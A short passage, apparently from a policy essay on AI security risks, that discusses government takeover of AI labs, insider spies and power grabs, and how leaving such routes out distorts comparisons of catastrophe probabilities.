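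A government might take over a lab, by law or by force. "Weight theft" is a poor term for this if a law compels the lab to hand over its model. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that emergency powers, once established for AI, may expand as the technology advances. They see an early sign of excessive control in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A government with sole control of a very capable model could use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign rivals.

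A government takeover might still improve protection against theft. In Dean's November poll, 17 of 27 people agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. But a takeover would not remove the danger of spies. The group in the January poll estimated a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or person under coercion, even if the project tried to screen them out.

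Leaving these dangers out can distort a ranking of the other three. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing catastrophe, adding them to three routes at 10% would raise the total risk from 27.1% to about 37.5%. A security measure that halved the risk of theft from 10% to 5% would leave that total unchanged if it also doubled the risk of a power grab by insiders from 5% to 10%. Anyone who left out power grabs would see only the improvement.
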